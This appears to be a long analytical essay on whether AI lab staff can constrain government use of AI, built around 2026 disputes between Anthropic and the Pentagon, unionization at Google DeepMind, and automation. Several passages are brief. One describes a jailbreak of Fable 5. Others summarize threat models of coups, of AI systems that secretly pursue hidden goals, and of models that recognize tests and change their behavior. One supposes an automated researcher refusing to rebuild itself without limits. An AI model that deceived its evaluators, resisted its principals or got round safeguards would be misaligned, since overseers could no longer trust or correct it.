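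The title referred to the Pentagon's bargaining method. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and the signers believed that officials were playing the companies against one another. Because the government could go to another lab, a company that expected the others to give in would see no point in holding out. The letter showed that employees at both Google and OpenAI objected, which was a sensible way to try to make refusal safer for either company.

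Signatures came in quickly. The first reports gave totals of about 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By February 28, 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees had signed, according to mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The organizers verified that signers worked at the companies but let them withhold their names from the public, and at one stage about half did. Lovely gives later totals of nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI.

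The signers made up a little over 2% of OpenAI's employees and roughly 0.5% of the about 190,000 people employed by Google's parent company, though the share among Google's AI researchers was presumably much higher. Much larger shares of staff signed the Maven letter of 2018 and the OpenAI letter of 2023, and the 2023 signers also threatened to leave. The 2026 signers asked their leaders to act but did not say what they would do if the leaders declined.

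Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

Google took longer to agree. More than 100 of its AI employees had written separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, Google's model. Dean had written during the dispute that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment. In April more than 560 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, because they would have no way of knowing about harmful uses. More than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers signed, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google then agreed to make its AI available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use" in classified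 work. OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and a startup called Reflection accepted the same wording. According to Lovely, Dean said nothing publicly about Google's agreement.

The letter therefore failed at both companies. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed, in their personal capacities, a court brief supporting Anthropic. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, but on constitutional and statutory grounds that Anthropic's lawyers had argued, so the employees probably deserve little credit for the result.

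### The June export directive

The second confrontation began at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, when Anthropic received an export control directive. The directive ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the suspension covered the company's own foreign employees.

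Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was generally available and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to selected users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. They could therefore apply to an engineer from Toronto working in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Paris.

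The government cited national security authorities but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method amounted to asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that this finding did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, though it did not claim that its safeguards were perfect. Public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud division had alerted officials, according to The Cairo Review. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the alarm was reasonable.

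Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, though the directive did not order a general shutdown. Checking users' citizenship would have been a large job, since customers build Claude into their own software and the person using it may be several steps removed from Anthropic.

The government restored access in stages. In late June it let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarized, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. He also wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

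### Who could impose costs on whom

In February the Pentagon wanted to keep using Anthropic's Claude. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military was using Claude in the war, so losing it overnight would have hurt the military. Even after the announcements of February 27, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

Amodei offered to keep supplying Anthropic's models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the military needed to switch. That was probably wise, since cutting off troops in wartime would have looked terrible and made the government more likely to invoke the Defense Production Act. But it means the February confrontation doesn't show what happens when a lab withdraws its work. The Pentagon lost a supplier gradually and replaced it with companies that accepted the clause Anthropic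 had refused.

In court, Anthropic presented evidence that the government's actions could lose it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It survived comfortably, since the Pentagon agreement would have brought in at most $100 million a year, a tiny part of its revenue. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist, because it was growing fast, had other customers and quickly won an injunction. A lab that depended on government contracts, or one whose judge agreed with the appeals court in Washington, might have given way.

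The June directive hurt Anthropic more than the first confrontation had, and it took the government less effort. One letter on a Friday afternoon forced the company to withdraw its best public model worldwide. Anthropic complied the same day, though it said the government was wrong. At the time, it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown was one of the company's negotiators and met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. The government let Anthropic offer its models again once the company accepted conditions.

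The government's power still had limits after June. It had reasons to want the models available, and it restored access in less than three weeks. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In August, while still defending the blacklisting in court, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. Anthropic's lead in AI capabilities seems to have done more to bring officials back than its refusal had, but those capabilities also gave the government a reason to control the model.

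The June directive's ban on foreign employees showed that the government could separate lab researchers from their work by nationality, without seizing the company or automating anyone's job. Using that power for long would be damaging, partly because it makes top foreign researchers harder to recruit, as the economist Tyler Cowen noted in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. But a government willing to accept the damage could use that power against staff who depend on visas long before machines could replace them.

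### The company's stand and its staff's

In February, Anthropic's executives, rather than its rank-and-file staff, refused the Pentagon's terms. Amodei conducted the correspondence, and in court the company presented its position as a matter of its founding purpose and "deeply held values".

Anthropic's staff may have influenced the decision in two ways. First, they had done the training and testing behind the claim that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". This influence came from expertise and did not require a threat to quit. Second, the executives may have feared losing staff if they gave in, since Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for caution. That seems likely to me given the incentives, but neither the emails nor the court's account shows that this fear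 determined the decision.

OpenAI and Google show more clearly what staff could do alone, because the employees who signed letters there disagreed with their executives. The executives signed with the government anyway. In February and the following months, labs kept their limits only where their leadership wanted them, despite the employees' letters.

The Pentagon did worry about people inside the lab, and argued in court that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, but the appeals court accepted that there was a security risk. If other courts follow the appeals court, a lab whose staff are known for strong views about military use could lose government work because of what they might train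 into a model, even if they never do it.

### Should unelected staff constrain an elected government?

The main moral objection to AI lab employees influencing defense decisions is that voters choose a government, not the employees, to make them. Trump put this crudely in the February 27 post, saying that the decision belonged to the commander in chief and the leaders a president appoints.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) made a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", and accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to a supplier that the military depends on and that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Officers who plan an operation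 around a system need to know that its maker will not dispute the mission halfway through.

The objection is stronger against staff than against companies. A company signs contracts that a court can enforce, and its customers know its terms in advance. Researchers who threaten to walk out answer to no one outside the lab, and some are citizens of other countries. Voters can't remove them as they could a president who misuses AI. People who like the idea of researchers blocking this administration's surveillance might object if researchers blocked military aid to an ally under a president they disliked. Knowing how a model fails also doesn't make someone a good judge of when a country should fight. Oppenheimer's panel conceded a similar limit to its own members' expertise in 1945.

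One reply is that people may refuse to do work they object to. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a customer can reject a vendor's terms and a vendor can refuse a customer's demands. On this view, the government did wrong only when it used powers outside the deal to punish Anthropic. Thayer largely accepts the right to refuse, so the two disagree less than it appears from the headlines. An individual employee has at least as strong a claim to that right as a company does. A civilian engineer has not enlisted, and winning an election does not entitle a government to that engineer's labor.

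This reply justifies open refusal, but not staying on the payroll while secretly working badly, which deceives the employer and leaves the government unable to plan. The "research strikes" that organizers of the new union at Google DeepMind have considered come close to that. The reply also does not settle the case in which everyone with the necessary skill refuses together. In February the Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal lost it a sale but was not a veto. If there had been no other supplier, the same refusal would have decided national policy. The democratic objection therefore grows stronger as staff gain leverage.

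Another reply is that an elected government can give unlawful orders. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and it would be odd to expect less of civilians. Lin's ruling is a reminder that the officials in this dispute could break the law. But the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so this reply supports Anthropic only if officials cannot be trusted to judge what is lawful. There is some reason not to trust them, because most of the people who built the model cannot see classified work, and a court may not hear about a secret program for years. The reply is a much weaker defense of Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons, which American law does not ban outright.

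The best reply on surveillance is that legislatures have not caught up with the technology. Congress wrote the privacy laws when no agency had enough analysts to read through everyone's purchased location records. The practice is lawful today largely because it used to be impractical, so it is a stretch to say that voters approved it. Lovely calls labor power one of the key levers over the industry "in the absence of legislation". A refusal can keep things roughly as they are until Congress decides.

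Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that Congress may have left the matter alone on purpose, and that a gap in the law gives private employees no special authority to fill it. That is fair, and it raises the question of whether the people refusing would accept a law that went against them. Anthropic has partly answered by obeying the June directive and by supporting a power to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has not said what it would do if Congress explicitly authorized the surveillance it refused to support.

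The executive branch was also acting without clear instructions from Congress. According to The Cairo Review, officials, cloud providers and labs improvised a decision in June about whether the public could use a model, and it remained unclear who had the authority to decide. The objection to lab staff defying the government is strongest when a legislature has debated and passed the policy they defy, and neither dispute in 2026 involved such a policy.

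## The argument that automation ends staff leverage, as stated by mid-2026

Researchers did not stop working in either dispute, so neither showed what a government would lose if they did. Several writers argued during those months that staff would soon lose the option of stopping work, because AI would take over their jobs. They were adapting a more general argument from 2025 about what happens to a government once machines can do the work it now needs people to do.

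### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A president who wants to jail opponents needs police to arrest them, guards to hold them and clerks to keep the records. If enough of these people refuse, the president can't do it, even if the law allows it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar applied this idea to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. People who seize power have usually needed many soldiers and officials to help or at least stand aside. A leader whose AI systems could do those jobs and obeyed nobody else could seize power without these people.

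*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people keep governments working roughly in their interests partly through deliberate means, such as voting and otherwise making their views known, and partly because governments depend on them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. That dependence gives governments a reason to educate people and treat them tolerably. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it matters more than elections and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

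Proponents of this argument cite, among other examples, the rentier state, a country whose government lives off oil or other outside income and needs little tax from its citizens. Such a government can ignore most of the population as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, other governments might behave the same way. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions are older than its oil industry. A country with strong courts and free elections might also get through automation better than the comparison suggests.

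Kulveit and colleagues' argument about security forces applies more closely to lab staff. A government can't badly mistreat the population from which its soldiers and police come, and individual soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. AI that did their work would weaken both checks. Some governments may want it for this reason, since AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't build up independent power or object on grounds of conscience. An AI researcher who won't help build a surveillance tool is in a similar position to a soldier who won't fire on a crowd. Researchers are much harder to replace at present, but a government would have far fewer of them to replace.

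Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. The paper examines "internal deployment", in which a lab uses a model itself without releasing it. A lab that used such models for its own research might improve them quickly without buying many more chips, so outsiders would see few signs of the progress. The paper adds that labor movements might have little leverage over a company with few human workers, and that developers could train AI workers not to strike.

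Stix and colleagues use a short calculation to illustrate how fast progress could become. Suppose better algorithms make a lab's computing three times as efficient each year, and AI researchers then raise that yearly factor to nine. A year's worth of progress at the old pace would now take half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, though it only halves the time needed. The factor of nine is an assumption, but the example shows how staff could have less time to react just as their position was weakening.

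Stix and colleagues fear that a lab could lose control of AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and that a company, or a few people inside it, could become powerful enough to threaten an elected government. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers gain unrestricted use of an unreleased model and gradually turn it to their own ends. Writers in 2026 also expected labs to need fewer people, but they worried that the state would gain the power that employees lost. Whether the company or the state is the bigger danger depends on who controls an automated lab.

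### The ladder and the spiral

jhallard published the fullest version of the argument after the February dispute. Most of the essay explains why coercing a frontier lab would fail today. The point about automation comes near the end, as a reason why coercion might later succeed.

The essay follows an invented conflict in which the government makes a series of growing demands on Anthropic:

1. **An existing model on the government's terms.** The government already uses the model and wants its restrictions lifted. The lab refuses, and the government uses its purchasing powers to get its way.
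2. **The newest model.** The first model has fallen behind, so the government asks for the latest one. It gets a contract without the disputed limits, but the model itself refuses some military and surveillance tasks.
3. **A new model built to order.** The government demands an equally capable version without the refusals. The lab replies that no such product exists and that the government can't even specify it in technical terms. The government wins the legal fight that follows.

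jhallard assumes that the government wins every round, because a state that cares enough can change the law. Courts did block some of the government's measures in 2026, so this is too simple as a forecast. But it lets jhallard ask what a government would actually get if the law were no obstacle.

The model the government gets in the first round loses value quickly, and within a year it may be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run at home. The third demand does more damage because it requires new work from the staff. They deliver the altered model, but slowly. Over the next month three or four senior people leave, probably starting with alignment researchers, whose work the order affected most and who can afford to give up their shares. Managers reorganize the remaining teams, new people have to learn fragile systems, and projects unrelated to the government slow down too.

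The lab's finances then suffer. jhallard says that labs trade at about 25 times their revenue and have promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars of computing power, assuming they can keep raising money. Open conflict with the government makes investors more cautious. The lab's failure would hurt the big cloud companies that supply it, so the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats. The government also gives the lab more classified work, which divides employees with security clearance from those without. As the shares fall, people who joined for the money leave as well. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

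Small losses can grow because a leading lab's advantages reinforce one another. A better model attracts more users, and their activity provides training data. Revenue attracts investors, whose money pays for chips and researchers. A better coding model also helps the staff build the next model, which jhallard considers the most important effect and the hardest for outsiders to see. As evidence, jhallard cites reports that xAI's staff used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off.

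The events of 2026 did not test most of this scenario, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, but they cast some doubt on the financial part. By June the government had publicly blacklisted Anthropic, yet the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $900 billion, about 28 times its annualized revenue for the first half of the year. Investors evidently thought its growth mattered more than its dispute with the Pentagon, or that the dispute would pass.

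### Two hundred researchers or fifteen executives

Coercion backfires in jhallard's scenario because the lab needs many people who are free to leave. But the labs are trying to end that dependence, a point jhallard credits to Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who raised it on Twitter. jhallard expects automation to reach support, operations and finance jobs first and software engineering next. It is unclear whether it will reach the core researchers, and jhallard says nobody inside the labs knows either.

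As the staff shrinks, a small group of executives makes more of the decisions. jhallard argues that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers "breaks when you squeeze it", while one run by 15 executives and their machines would be more like a defense contractor, which governments have decades of experience with.

One reason for the difference is that executives' decisions are easier to observe. An official can find out whether a chief executive has signed a contract, and can respond by threatening legal action or pressing the board to replace them. It is much harder to tell whether a researcher is working slowly because of protest, exhaustion or the difficulty of the problem, and firing the researcher only makes the loss permanent. The 200 researchers also don't need to coordinate. If 50 of them separately decide to stop cooperating, the lab is in trouble, and the government has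 no leader to negotiate with.

A government that wants a capable and cooperative lab can try to get a capable lab to cooperate more, or help a cooperative one improve. jhallard lists six tools for doing this, including redirecting chips, offering money and using visas to steer researchers toward favored companies. Nearly all of them do little to move know-how between labs. Installing a friendly chief executive wouldn't help much at present either, because the government still couldn't make a researcher "show up and sprint 80 hours a week".

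Automation would make both approaches easier. If machines did most of the research, replacing the chief executive might be enough to redirect the lab. And if a model's weights contained the skill of a good researcher, including know-how that people had never written down, a government could order one lab to give another a copy.

### Nationalization by patience

jhallard describes four ways in which the conflict could settle down:

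- The government picks a willing but weaker lab and gives it money, chips and contracts. Its rivals fall away, and progress slows without the competition.
- Several labs compete to be the easiest partner for the government, and their safety standards start to follow the wishes of whichever administration is in power.
- Researchers and investors move abroad or to open-source projects, and the United States loses its lead.
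- The government waits until automation has made the researchers unnecessary, then takes control through the executives.

The last of these is "nationalization by patience", which jhallard thinks may be the most likely in the long run. It is also the only one that might leave the government in control of a lab at or near the frontier. But jhallard doubts that politicians will wait, because they are under pressure to act now. In early 2026 jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months, and the government could easily lose that lead by disrupting its own labs.

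A whole company would find it hard to move abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use existing export controls to stop a lab from moving large numbers of chips, and could also block the financial transactions. Individual researchers could still leave, but they would need somewhere with enough chips to continue their work. A threat to emigrate is therefore weaker than a threat to join another American lab, and moving to another American lab does the government little harm if that lab is willing to help it.

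Waiting also has risks for the government that jhallard mostly leaves out. The government would have to guess when a lab no longer needed its researchers, which is hard to judge from outside. It would set off the departures it was trying to avoid if it acted too soon, and if it waited too long, the executives might have become powerful enough to resist, as Stix and colleagues fear.

### A deadline from the stock market

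mhdempsey, in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, gave the argument a date. The essay appeared within about a week of the February confrontation and deals with safety research, the work of making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. mhdempsey, who does not work in the field, argues that the researchers themselves are the last real constraint on how labs behave, because laws, markets and voluntary promises have all proved weak. But a threat to leave only works if it creates a problem that the lab can't solve another way. If AI does 40% of a junior safety researcher's work and the share keeps rising, the threat loses force. mhdempsey suggests that this kind of talent may stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months.

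These figures are guesses. The essay's prediction that safety researchers will soon become less scarce seems at first to conflict with its argument that safety research is among the hardest work to automate, since models increasingly recognize tests and change their behavior. The explanation may be that the lab decides what it needs. Executives who want to release a product could accept a poor automated safety check, or do without one. If their employer cares little about how well the work is done, staff can therefore lose their leverage before AI can do it well.

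mhdempsey notes that safety staff may depend on the leverage of more highly valued colleagues. Researchers who make models more capable often care about safety too, and a lab may fund safety work partly to keep them. If that is right, safety researchers will keep some influence for as long as the lab needs those colleagues.

The other deadline is when the labs go public. mhdempsey expected OpenAI and Anthropic to do so within 6 to 18 months, after which they would answer to investors who want growth, and goodwill toward researchers would fade quickly. Anthropic filed to go public about seven months after that prediction. mhdempsey proposed making safety part of the business while staff still have influence. For example, customers' contracts could require it, and liability rules could make an unsafe system expensive for whoever sells it.

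Hundreds of people at competing companies signed a letter about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but mhdempsey doubts that anyone will organize a similar petition about how to test a model for deception. Many of a lab's important decisions are similarly technical, so staff may have little collective influence over them even while the lab still needs everyone.

### Lovely on what staff can and can't change

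In May, just after Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionize, the journalist Lovely wrote that leading AI researchers are working hard to make themselves obsolete. Lovely expects them to lose their leverage first and everyone else to lose theirs afterward. On this view, lab staff are an early case of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, and other workers have a stake in what the staff do while they still have leverage.

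Lovely thinks staff can influence whether their employer signs a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to stop the company from automating AI research, which is its main goal. If that is right, staff can't prolong their own leverage by delaying automation. Even the claim about contracts looks optimistic, given that Google and OpenAI both signed over their employees' objections.

Lovely's history of DeepMind shows that its founders were scarce enough to win promises from Google but had no good way to enforce them once Google owned the company. When they sold DeepMind in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Facebook would not guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to the board and promised to keep DeepMind's technology away from militaries. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, but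 they stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. Google later dropped the military restriction as well.

### The June exchange

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related claim in June, after the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that the government "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively". He listed this with other constraints on the government, such as its need to stay ahead of China and its interest in successful share sales by the labs. Cowen expected officials to take some precautions and then allow the models back, perhaps with more safeguards, and they did something close to that before the end of the month.

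Curran replied that automated researchers would remove this limit. Kirsch added that the lab would then have nobody left to object or blow the whistle. If both are right, the government's inability to run a lab, which Cowen offered as reassurance, has been protecting people from what the government might do with one, and automation would end that protection.

Cowen's post gave no argument for the claim about nationalization, but others have argued for it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that nationalization would bring reviews, licenses and compliance rules that make discoveries less likely. It also expects companies to seek political favors. jhallard's scenario suggests a different reason, which is that staff would slow down and leave.

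Curran's reply is strong against jhallard's reason but weaker against R Street's. Automated researchers would not resign when the government took over, and they would not need months to learn a departed colleague's systems. But officials would still have to decide what the automated researchers should work on and how to divide the computing power. An agency could waste excellent automated researchers on a project that a senator wanted.

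The government also has little experience to build on. The federal office that evaluates frontier models is far from being able to run a lab, even with automated staff. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress in August, recommended that Congress give the office at least $84 million a year. Anthropic spent more than that every two days on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

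However, Cowen's claim is probably too general, because a government's ability to run a lab seems to depend a good deal on whether its staff are willing. The Army ran Los Alamos successfully when the scientists wanted to be there, and nearly lost the laboratory when they left. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. In that case, many of the staff might welcome the government, since they would have fewer other job offers.

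### Research taste and the thin loop

One answer to Curran is that AI may be able to run experiments long before it can judge which ones are worth running. A government would then still need the people with research taste. Their judgment is most valuable when computing power is scarce, because each bad experiment takes up chips that a better one could have used. A state with plenty of chips might make up for worse judgment by running more experiments. But all the leading labs say they have too little computing power, and a government that took over one of them would inherit the shortage.

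Research taste is less certain to stay human. People seem to acquire it largely by running many experiments and seeing which ones work. An automated lab would run far more experiments than any person could, and would keep a record of the results. So research taste may only delay the end of staff leverage, and nobody in the exchange had good evidence on for how long.

A possible answer to Kirsch is that labs will keep a "thin loop" of people who approve the machines' plans and check their results. Even a few people could object, and a single whistleblower can expose a secret project, whereas withholding work usually takes many people. Automation could therefore end the staff's ability to slow a project years before it ended their ability to tell a journalist about it.

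A few people overseeing the AI would still be a much weaker check than a large staff. Whoever controls the lab would choose who stays, and it is easier to find 20 loyal people than 2,000. The 20 might also depend on the AI to know what it was doing. A lab could assign other AI systems to audit the work and report abuses to an outside body, and these systems might catch things that people would miss. But someone would have to set this up in advance and keep the government or the executives from switching it off.

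### The argument in six premises

No single writer sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together, their claims come to this:

1. A government that wants the best AI needs the work of particular people at the frontier labs.
2. Enough of those people, at enough labs, would refuse some uses of AI that the government could not simply go elsewhere.
3. Their refusal would cost the government enough to change its decision.
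4. AI systems will become able to do these people's work, including deciding what to research.
5. Labs will then stop depending on the people.
6. The executives of an automated lab will do what the government wants, or the government will be able to take the lab over and run it.

If the first three premises are true, staff have leverage now. If the next two are also true, they will lose it. The conclusion that the government could then direct frontier AI without the staff's consent also requires the last premise.

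### Whether staff have leverage to lose

There is good evidence that the government depends on lab staff as long as it wants to stay at the frontier. Meta's failure to catch up by hiring expensive researchers suggests that a government could not easily do so either. The evidence that a few exceptional people make the difference is weaker. jhallard says that a researcher in the top 1% might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile, but high pay can reflect fashion as well as ability. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* calls the engineer who is worth ten others a legend as old as the software industry. If success comes from teams, a lab could probably survive losing any three or four people, and more staff would have to leave to have the same effect.

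The claim that enough staff would refuse is the weakest part of the case that they have leverage now. Only a small share of employees signed the February letter, and the signers did not threaten to leave. Some staff presumably agree with the government, and others think their lab will do less harm than whoever would replace it.

jhallard's scenario avoids this problem, since people can lose enthusiasm without agreeing on a demand. But a slowdown of that kind is a poor way to influence anyone. jhallard describes it as unnoticeable to the government and subconscious for most employees. A government that doesn't notice the cost won't change its policy to avoid it, and even if it does notice, nobody has told it what to do to get the staff back to full effort. The slowdown would make coercion less useful without giving staff a say in what the government does. To have leverage, they need to make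 a demand that the government can meet.

How much a refusal would matter also depends on how worried the government is. A reader who replied to *Soft Nationalization*, an essay skeptical that the government would seize the labs outright, argued that a seizure would depend mainly on official concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review likewise expects the decision to depend on how governments see the risks and on leaps in AI development. A frightened government might accept slower progress at a lab in exchange for control, or even prefer it. The staff's threat would then fail when they most wanted it to work. But a government that feared losing a race with China would have more to lose from a slowdown, so fear could strengthen either side's position.

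### Whether automation would end it

These writers had little evidence that AI would soon be able to do all of the researchers' work, and relied mainly on the labs' stated plans and the rapid improvement of coding tools. Lovely noted industry talk that full automation of AI research could arrive in 2026, but expected it to take longer. The disagreement about research taste is also about whether AI will soon be able to do all of the researchers' work.

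If the technology does arrive, labs will have strong reasons to depend on it. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers a lab has, so replacing them is worth more than replacing anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and they expect competing governments to face the same pressure.

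But partial automation can make the remaining people more valuable. If AI makes each researcher five times as productive, losing one sets the lab back more than it used to, until the AI can do that person's share as well. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026 while its models were taking over more of the work. This shows that a lab can keep hiring for a while as it automates, but not that researchers became harder to replace, since many of the new employees presumably worked in sales and support. Staff leverage could rise before it falls, and staff who assumed a steady decline would misjudge when to use it.

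### Whether the state would gain what staff lose

jhallard, Curran and Kirsch all move fairly quickly from the staff's loss to the state's gain. The premise that executives would comply, or that the government could replace them, deserves more attention than it gets. Governments do have more ways to pressure executives than researchers. Yet it was Anthropic's executives who refused the Pentagon in February, while executives at OpenAI, and some weeks later at Google, made deals with it despite their employees' objections. So a lab without researchers could still say no, though it would depend on the views of a handful of people.

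Automation could also strengthen those executives. A company that no longer feared losing its staff would be less vulnerable in a conflict with the government, and it might have intelligence and cyber capabilities that the government needed. Stix and colleagues think such a company could come to rival a state. In the United States this seems less likely than government control, at least while the government can act quickly, because the police could still reach the company's buildings, chips and bank accounts. But it is a serious possibility, and the argument for nationalization by patience mostly ignores it.

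The AI systems might also fail to cooperate. An automated researcher trained to refuse certain military tasks could in principle refuse to build a version of itself without those limits, though a government might reasonably see this as sabotage by the staff who trained it. Kulveit and colleagues raise the worse possibility that nobody controls the systems, in which case the government would not gain the leverage the staff had lost.

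The argument also applies only to staff's power to withhold work. Even if the state gained control of the labs, former staff could try to persuade legislators and the public, as the atomic scientists did after World War II.

### What follows for staff

mhdempsey and Lovely both conclude that staff should use their leverage before it disappears. This follows only if using it now would achieve something that lasts. A strike might persuade a lab to reject one contract, but the lab could sign the next one after it had automated the strikers' jobs. The strike would also give it another reason to hurry. A government that knew the staff's position was getting weaker could agree to their terms for a year or two and then change them.

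Staff would do better to use their temporary leverage to secure commitments that don't depend on it. A private promise from an employer is a poor choice, as DeepMind's founders found. A law would be safer, though Congress can repeal it and most lab staff have no special influence over Congress. Under mhdempsey's proposal to write safety requirements into customers' contracts, customers could sue over a breach long after the lab had stopped needing the researchers who asked for the requirements. But commercial customers care mostly about whether the product works, and they have little reason to insist on limits to what the Pentagon does with it.

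## Unions, strikes and resignation pledges in 2026

The open letters of early 2026 asked executives to turn down military work, but the signers threatened no action if they were ignored. Some staff then looked for ways to make their requests harder to ignore. Google DeepMind employees in London tried to form a union, and people in and around the labs discussed a pledge under which many researchers would resign together if their employer crossed an agreed line. Both ideas address the weakness of resigning alone, which is that the lab usually carries on and the person who quit no longer has any bargaining power over it.

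### The Google DeepMind union drive

*Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) traces the union drive to February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google's classified deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 added to employees' anger. Google's work for the Israeli military also troubled some employees, according to Lovely.

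In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Only existing CWU members took part, as Nolan (2026) made clear in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, although news reports called it a vote to unionize. The result is therefore weak evidence of what their colleagues want. *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU's statement, gives the percentage but not the number of votes.

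The organizers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said the campaign would include protests and "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

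Google declined to recognize the CWU and its partner, Unite, but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Under British rules, the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior executives to the first meeting, on July 1. A CWU officer said afterward that the talks had stalled. DeepMind denied this and said the parties had agreed on how to define the group the unions would represent. At the meeting, an employee read out a letter in which organizers accused the company of closing or restricting internal chat groups and reprimanding people who got around the restrictions. DeepMind replied that staff had other ways to express their views.

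On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot if it finds enough support. Google would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. The application covers about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, though *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200. In early December the organizers were still waiting for the ballot, which they expected within months. They need more votes for the union than against it, and they hope over half of the eligible staff will take part.

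In April, a new British employment law lowered some of the thresholds for union recognition. Unions also gained a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### What recognition would give the union

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google may not have to bargain over its Pentagon contracts. DeepMind argues that employees can bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company signs. It seems to be right about the scope of compulsory bargaining, because British law requires an employer that loses a recognition ballot to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Bargaining over anything else needs the employer's agreement. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining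 over exactly those three subjects.

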